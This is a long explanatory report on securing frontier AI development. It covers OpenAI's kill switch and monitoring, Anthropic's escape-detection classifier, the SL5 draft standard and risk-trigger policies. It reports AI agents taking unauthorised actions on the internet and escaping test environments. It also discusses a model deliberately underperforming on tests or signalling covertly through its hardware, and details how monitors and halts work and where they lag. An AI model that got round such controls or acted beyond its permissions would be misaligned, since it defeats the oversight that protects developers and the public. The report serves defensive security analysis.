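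The cluster still needs some connections for logging, authentication and measurements. When OpenAI had teams of agents attack the system, they found that almost every one of these services had flaws that gave limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Containment therefore depends partly on monitoring and on staff responding to alarms.

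OpenAI fixed the flaws and now runs such tests continually with its strongest models. Researchers gave the attacking agents code and hints, which makes a failed attack more reassuring. But each test applies only to the models and systems of that time, and a more capable model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

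### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs that use models. Each job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before the model produces output for it. If someone has revoked that permission, the job gets no more output, though CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job's program may keep running.

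The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails, which is the safer choice but means a fault could interrupt a great deal of research.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor orders the halt. After a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If detection took 15 minutes, as in September, and staff used all 30 minutes, an agent could work for about 46 minutes before it stopped. An automatic stop would shorten this considerably but also interrupt more legitimate work.

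### Anthropic's August measures and its central records

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, before it knew of the incidents. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

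The company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It also built a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the block doesn't wait for a human decision, it can work at the speed of the agent, provided the classifier detects the problem.

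Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow similar rules. The default is a sandbox that connects only to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access, and confirm that the assigned tasks are solvable. They must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no internet access, which may turn out to be false.

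These rules mostly cover tests, but agents also do everyday development work. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and aims to meet it by January 1, 2027. Such records could help developers connect events that look harmless separately, which OpenAI failed to do between May and July.

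The records would also bring together information that compartments are meant to keep apart, so they would need strict protection. The company would still have to decide how much to tell outsiders. Casar asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and said Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

### Guidelines for AI insiders

Published guidelines have only begun to cover the threat from a developer's own models. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues mentions misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, but has no specific measures against them yet. Its general measures would still restrict such models, since a cap on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model is sending it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does cover models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems.

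The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that risks now arise during development itself and that developers urgently need new technical practices. The institute wants to help the industry work out these practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company already requires an approved safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for research jobs that use agents. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

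## What would protection against the strongest states take?

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 therefore takes the most sensitive work off the internet.

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force thanks contributors including OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though not all contributors necessarily endorse everything in the draft. This first version covers only measures that take years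 to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. A developer that implemented all of them would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

### The attacker

The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, equivalent to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Such an attacker probably knows of unpublished flaws in any commercial product the developer uses, so the draft calls for physical barriers where possible, because they still work when software fails.

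A state might make this effort against a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, which is the draft's main use case. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would give up less by isolating that model. A company that depends on customers using its best model could hardly isolate it from them, and in 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether models could serve customers at all under SL5.

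Thiergart argued that if China and the United States were almost level in AI, each would have a growing incentive to sabotage the other's models. A developer that lost weeks or months just as AI research began to accelerate might never catch up. The draft therefore covers tampering and disruption as well as theft, and its protections extend beyond the weights to research code, incoming data and the model's outputs.

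### The air gap and the enclaves

The draft puts development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped "SL5 Network", which has no connection to any outside network. An attacker who knows a secret flaw in a firewall or remote-login program then has no connection through which to exploit it.

An air gap is not enough by itself, because people still carry equipment and data across it. RAND names Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably got into the isolated plant on a removable drive.

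Only the weight enclaves hold the protected weights, and they form a second boundary inside the SL5 Network's outer boundary. An intruder who gets into the rest of the network, for instance through untested code that an AI model has written, still has to break into an enclave and then get the weights out past the hardware cap on outgoing data.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the strongest model could stay under the cap by sending out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

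A developer may have several enclaves, each within one site, but weights can move between them only on encrypted drives. A cable fast enough to carry weights between enclaves would also let a thief take them quickly.

Under the draft, the outer network can span several sites, so engineers could work over an encrypted link from a protected office in San Francisco, for example. This partly solves a problem Thiergart raised in 2025, that few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

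All traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". If one device has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the traffic.

### Rooms built like a spy agency's

US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information in specially built rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The draft borrows from ICD 705, the government's rules for these rooms, and applies them wherever people or machines can reach the SL5 Network, including the office in San Francisco.

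| Requirement | Attack it answers |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling that form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them | Break-ins and spying from outside |
| Soundproofing | Listening through the walls |
| Radio shielding and specially conditioned power | Reading data from the faint signals or power use of computers |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Bugged phones and hidden transmitters |
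| Entrances with two interlocking doors | Following an employee in, or borrowing a badge |
| Motion sensors, with a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes depending on how the room stores its secrets | Entry when nobody is there |
| At least two authorised people present | A bribed or blackmailed employee acting alone |
| Protected conduits for cables that leave the building from an enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted | Wiretaps |

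One reason for the ban on devices is that, according to RAND, a USB cable sold for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Machines that process the protected models also need shielded cabinets inside the shielded room. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Attenuation in decibels is

*A* = 10 log₁₀(*P*₁ / *P*₂)

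where *P*₁ is the power of the signal inside and *P*₂ the power that gets out. At 100 decibels, only one part in 10 billion escapes. The cabinets protect against a listening device that someone has already smuggled into the room. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason, which is that an advanced AI model might learn to vary the signals its own hardware gives off and use them to communicate secretly.

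Not every developer would need every rule. Soundproofing a room does almost nothing to protect a terabyte of weights, but it matters a great deal if engineers discuss secret training methods there. The draft says the choice of rules should depend on whether the developer worries only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and models that act on their own.

The government decides whether a room meets the standard for a real SCIF. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would decide, though the draft lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. This arrangement is weak because an executive who finds a fault might have to delay a very expensive data centre. The draft also leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that protected areas may share with other parts of a building.

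### Chips, suppliers and incoming data

The draft requires AI chips inside an enclave to have a stronger form of confidential computing than current chips offer. The chips also need protection against someone opening them up to read the weights. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

Developers cannot add these features to chips they already own. The manufacturer has to include them before it finalises the chip's design, so the draft tells developers to negotiate before then and to write the features into purchase contracts. Few companies make leading AI chips, so any one developer has limited bargaining power. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

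A state could also alter a chip at the factory and so bypass every other safeguard. The draft therefore extends tamper protection to design and manufacturing, and applies security requirements to subcontractors. Developers would inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

Testing a sample can show whether a chip design works as promised, but it is unlikely to catch a few altered chips. Suppose a spy swaps 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the developer tests 500 at random. The chance that the sample includes an altered chip is about 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 5%.

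An attacker could also contaminate the data a developer brings in from outside. All outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software scans for poisoned training examples and for text meant to hijack an AI system. People then review what the software flags. The developer records which version of the software checked each piece of data, so that it can recheck the data when the software improves.

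### Training one model at three sites

The ban on moving weights between sites over a network may be the rule that burdens developers most. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights at three sites at once. In the usual method, each site works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results before the next step. At two bytes per weight, each site has 2 terabytes to share per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the sites have to combine results 4,320 times a day.

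Under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, sending a single update would take about 231 days. If a courier instead delivers the update on an encrypted drive within 24 hours, the average rate is 23 megabytes per second. But the sites can then combine their work only once a day.

The developer would have to change how it trains. Each site could train its own copy for a day, after which couriers would bring the changes together. If *W* is the set of weights that all three sites start with, and *Δ*₁, *Δ*₂ and *Δ*₃ are the changes that each makes during the day, they would all start the next day with

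*W* + (*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + *Δ*₃) / 3

A 90-day run would then have 90 exchanges instead of almost 390,000. The three copies would diverge during each day, and averaging them could lose some of what each had learned.

Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, but concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. Reinforcement learning suits daily exchanges better than earlier stages of training do, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. Two of the sites could run the attempts with day-old weights and send the resulting text to the third, which would do the training. At 6 bytes per word and three quarters of a word per token, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would let each site send about 1.9 billion tokens a day, which may not be enough for a frontier training run.

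Research on verifying limits on AI also suggests that the problem is real. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests whether deliberately slowing the connections between groups of chips could block training while still letting finished models run. The SL5 draft would impose a similar restriction as a side effect.

Every drive a courier carries is another copy of the weights that could be stolen, so the encryption keys should travel separately. A drive could also bring malware into an enclave, as probably happened in Iran.

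The developer might do better to train in one very large enclave and send the finished model to the others by courier, if it can find a site with enough power. It could also train across sites until the model was nearly capable enough to require SL5. But it would have to predict when that would happen, and a thief could take an earlier checkpoint and continue training it.

### Three questions without answers

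Thiergart and colleagues say that three uncertainties could change the design, including whether private background checks are good enough or developers need the government's help. The two-person rules work well against a lone thief, but a state with $1 billion and several years could try to recruit both people.

According to the draft, it is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. The draft describes the best current methods as insufficient against sophisticated attackers and says that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. This may be the most serious gap in the design. The air gap doesn't help, since a model has to learn from outside data, and human reviewers mostly see only what the software has already flagged. A backdoor that got through would end up in a model that the developer trusts and uses for its own research.

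The other uncertainty is whether encryption will protect long-distance links. A developer can put guards and alarms around a cable between two neighbouring buildings but not around hundreds of kilometres of fibre, so it has to rely on encryption. An attacker could record the traffic and wait for a way to read it. ProtoThema reported in December 2026 that the NSA had warned of a significant threat to encryption from undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, although US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. The Rule of Two protects against a fault in one manufacturer's product, but it would not help if both products used the same encryption method and someone broke it.

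Research code, experimental results and model outputs cross these links, but the weights do not. If long links prove impossible to secure, the ban on moving weights over them will have to stay, and training across sites may have to stop. Good evidence that long links are secure could justify relaxing the ban.

### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The task force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the non-profit that hosts the project, gives an apparently earlier target of three to six months.

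RAND allows the fastest developers about six months to put all of SL3 in place. Six months can be enough for SL5 only if the protected buildings already exist and have the right chips in them. The developer would have to pay for most of this preparation before it knew whether it would ever need SL5, but it could keep working normally until it did.

The timetable may also be too slow. IST thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research. According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models that most need SL5 could exist at least a year before the protection does.

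### Anthropic's trial of isolated working

Anthropic has tried some of this on a small scale. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old safety targets, describes a "Mock Secure Research Environment" that the company proposed in February 2026. The environment would simulate Anthropic's main work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections called "green lines", and matching physical controls. The aim was to learn how these conditions would affect productivity.

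In April, Anthropic gave itself until May 15 to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timing. On May 5 it postponed the deadline to September 30 and moved staff to more general security improvements. Anthropic also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

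On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. The company planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The prototype did not focus on physical security, which Anthropic had set aside in favour of other work. That is a large omission for a trial of defences against states. An isolated network in an ordinary office shows how researchers cope without the internet, but not how they would cope with sealed rooms, escorts and a ban on phones, or whether a spy could get in. Anthropic marked the goal as completed anyway, saying it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". In the same update, it added physical security at its data centres to its current goals.

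Anthropic did not publish how much the trial reduced productivity, which is the result other developers would most want to know. It also did not say whether the trial had changed its view of isolated networks. Its plan to start with running models is consistent with its doubts, since running a finished model on an isolated network is easier than doing research on one.

### A simpler building

Some security engineers think that developers should give up more flexibility than the task force asks. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start from the losses that a data centre must prevent and then remove every step and feature it can do without. The result resembles a factory, with fixed software, no network connection and very few staff. Users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see "limited upside" in adding controls to general-purpose systems instead.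 This is a fair challenge to the draft, whose outer network still has to support everyday research.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a similar design for running trained models and concludes that developers could build it today with proven technology. The design uses data diodes (hardware that lets data flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

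This view is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 verdict, but it covers a narrower task. The facility would only run models, so a state could still steal a model during training, before it is moved there. The facility's fixed software and limited connections also make it unsuitable for most customers. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It still needs detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that it works against a real attacker.

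### What a government could add

Some of what the draft requires is available only through a government. Government contractors can get encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft's, and can use chip factories the US government has approved as trusted. Government agencies also know things about foreign spies that companies do not.

Two economic arguments support public help. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security by itself may also fall behind rivals that don't.

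Nevo proposes that the US government first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and then build small prototypes for running models. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the US national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. These exercises would do much to solve the problem that no private company can realistically test SL5.

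Other proposals need less money. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls on the US Commerce Department to map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated a national deterrence strategy, which would threaten consequences for states that steal or sabotage AI, as most important. Deterrence could work even where defences fail, but only if the victim notices the theft and can tell who did it.

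The same experts ranked public-private partnerships sixth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain business from such partnerships. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

In December 2026, former US officials made the case again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, who said developers would benefit from classified threat assessments but acknowledged that isolating their systems could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied, according to ProtoThema, that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires government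 and industry to work together.

### The risks of a powerful protector

A government that helps to protect a model also gets closer to controlling it. If the government owned the data centre, it would control the doors, the power and the guards. Chips that hide the weights from the data centre's owner would offer some protection, but a government could order the company to hand over the encryption keys.

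Intelligence agencies have mixed motives as testers too. An agency that breaks into foreign systems may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and exploit it elsewhere. Nevo would require companies to quickly fix critical flaws that testers find, but a company can't fix a flaw that the agency doesn't report.

Secrecy is another drawback. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* for treating AI developers as strategic national assets, even though he has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He supports making companies disclose their safety tests but thinks disclosure alone cannot stop foreign spies. That seems right, but if the work becomes classified, journalists and independent researchers will find it harder to learn how a company or a government uses its most powerful models.

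Government methods could also slow the research they are meant to protect. Thiergart thinks US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that dividing up secrets in the usual way would reduce its productivity too much. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and she doubts that developers could replace them. She would rather adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary.

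Forms of government help differ a lot in how much control they give the state over the model. A warning about a foreign operation, a certified encryption device or an inspection of a protected room gives it little. A government-owned data centre gives it much more, so developers and legislators would need to decide beforehand who may order a copy of the weights, who may run the model there, and which court or other independent body could refuse permission.

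## Which risk criteria should trigger stricter security?

Most frontier developers name conditions in advance and tighten security once a model meets one of them. This approach is meant to strengthen security before a theft occurs, without spending heavily to protect models that no state wants. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months.

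Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The approach suits dangers that do not exist yet. In 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, and few managers would have paid to defend one against a foreign intelligence service. But they could agree in advance on what would justify the expense.

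### From a dangerous ability to a security control

An if-then rule must specify a dangerous ability, a way to test for it, and the level of security required once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies all three for biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools they had in 2021.

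OpenAI runs automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a risk threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies by outsiders. Security for a High model must include strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and third-party audits.

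The tests have to approximate the best an attacker could do. A thief would strip out the model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software around it. The company treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. If a model underperformed on purpose, OpenAI would use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

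This design covers only dangers that a company can measure. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI puts help with nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study it without classified information.

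### Capability, compute, incidents and use

A model's capabilities are the criterion most closely tied to its danger, but a developer can test them only after training at least part of the model. The amount of computing needed for training is known before it starts. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that new legal duties should apply to large companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. It also conceded that dangerous models may eventually need less computing, so lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities.

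At the pace of algorithmic progress estimated for 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, far below a threshold set at 10²⁵. Training compute is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding when to tighten security. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full round of tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, or after six months of other improvements.

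Incidents can reveal what the tests missed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had placed any model at Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Anthropic also expanded its security work after its models' intrusions. It had another incident to consider, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A trigger based on incidents can't protect the first victim, so it can only supplement the other criteria.

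How a developer uses a model can also make the same weights more dangerous. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving people. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity ability internally on a large scale. Triggers based on use are easy to observe, because the developer grants the access itself. The developer can also respond by removing access, which is much faster than building a new data centre.

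### What makes a trigger usable

People outside the team that built a model should be able to tell whether it has met a risk criterion. Some of the published wording makes this hard. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but experts could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many".

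The developer also has to set the threshold before it sees the results. Once a model is finished, the developer has spent a great deal of money on it and customers are waiting, so it is easy to decide that a vague threshold hasn't been met.

Tests are imprecise, so a trigger needs a margin too. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can do half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the developer tests it on 100 of them. A model exactly at the danger level would score below 50 about 46% of the time by chance. If the developer sets the trigger at 40 instead, it misses such a model only about 2% of the time, though it will sometimes tighten security for a model that didn't need it.

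Adding more tasks to a test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't help if the testers used weak methods, which make the whole score too low. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, the company replaced that figure with informal estimates of how later models would perform, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin. Dropping the figure was honest, but poor measurements are normally a reason for a larger margin, and outsiders could have checked a rough number more easily than an informal estimate.

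### What four companies have promised

| Company and version | What triggers stricter security | Security owed | Who decides | If it isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, highly trusted systems that could commit sabotage, automated research | The company's own plan: at least ASL-3 for weapons, other measures for the rest. Its advice to the whole industry: about SL4 for new weapons and automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A firm promise to delay in only two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
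| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: a list of practices. Critical: not yet specified | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | High: no release. Critical: no further development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in fields including biology, cybersecurity and AI research | Recommended levels based on RAND's, from SL2 to SL4 | Internal governance councils | Release waits for an approved safety case |
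| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would help to carry out defined cyber, chemical or biological catastrophes | Access for a small group, with protection against theft | Senior managers | High risk: no release. Critical risk: no further development |

Google DeepMind and Meta may have revised their policies since 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI was still rating models against the 2025 definitions.

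At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive, who also answers for revenue, has the final say over a costly delay. There are some checks. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, although the company's framework lets management decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve any decision that rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. Anthropic also shows its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and takes anonymous complaints.

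### Anthropic's policy in practice

Anthropic's policy has the longest record. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in later.

Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 security, published in October 2024, included fake model weights as bait for intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, even though it had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a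 long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

The trigger worked in that uncertainty about the risk led to safeguards. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable and that the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The trigger worked less well as a warning to others, because a company that says "we cannot rule this out" has a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

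On May 14, 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it came due, so it should expect outsiders to suspect that the deadline influenced its analysis.

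In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set this threshold.

Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strictest security is among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. It also stopped listing controls for future levels. A developer should instead make a strong argument that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

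The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the named RAND level and the recommended limits on insiders. Four more versions of the policy followed between April and July 2026. Two of them revised the threshold for automated research, which is hard to reconcile with settling a trigger in advance.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to the public depends on all developers, not only the most careful one. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also doubts that any company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

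A simple calculation shows the force of this for theft. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and a state has a 10% chance of stealing from each of the first two and a 60% chance of stealing from the third. If the attempts are independent, it obtains at least one model with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 68%

The total risk falls only to 64% if the first developer spends heavily to cut its own risk to 1%, but it falls to 27% if the third developer catches up with the other two.

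The calculation assumes that the three models are equally good. If one developer has a clear lead, it holds the only copy worth stealing, so its security matters most. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected.

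Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which Anthropic thinks is likely. In cases that neither promise covers, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. A single secretive rival is also enough to keep the second promise from taking effect, because companies rarely publish strong evidence about their security.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair point about the text, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many readers thought.

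thezvi makes a different criticism in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects any frontier developer to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like companies to honour thresholds even then. That would sometimes waste money, but if a company keeps only the commitments it still agrees with, outsiders can't rely on them much and rivals have less reason to make their own.

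The collective-action argument is also stronger for pauses than for security. A developer falls further behind each day it stops training. It loses much less by requiring a second approval for access to its weights or deleting forgotten copies, and these controls help even if no other developer adopts them. Anthropic's argument is persuasive for an isolated campus costing billions, but it would be a weak reason to omit the cheaper controls.

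### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability, its highest threshold, in Astra, a model still in development. In response, it began introducing tighter isolation and stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

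The confirmation came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment with experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

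OpenAI gained more than three weeks by acting on "cannot rule out", which supports a cautious trigger. The 2025 framework also requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. It wrote the new requirements during August while smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run, and on September 1 it declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

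OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice by delaying work, and the new controls may have been good. But the company had not set a standard before it had a model to release, so outsiders could not check the controls against one. When a framework leaves an entry blank, the developer has to decide which controls are enough just when it most wants to continue.

Since then, OpenAI has relied less on single thresholds. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time for its safety standards. An advantage of a review at every stage is that it happens even if tests underestimate a model.

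### A model that might automate AI research

Suppose a developer's newest model speeds up its own research. Before, the company's effective compute grew ninefold a year, from three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient. Now it expects 27-fold growth. Because these gains multiply, the speed-up is a ratio of logarithms:

*s* = ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5

Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, which from this starting point means 81-fold growth, and automation must plausibly account for much of it. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level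 requires either a superhuman research agent or the development of a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

| Speed of progress | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Below the threshold, unless the model could replace the research staff | Probably High: the listed security practices |
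| 2 times | Threshold met: about SL4 recommended for the industry. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of AI development and outside review of its risk reports | Still High |
| 5 times, for several months | As above | Critical: halt until a standard exists |

The rows match only roughly because the two companies start from different baselines. Still, if a model doubled the pace of AI progress, one policy would call for defences against leading states and the other for ordinary good practice. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development and SL4 for models that fully automate it. Meta's 2025 framework had no threshold for automated research.

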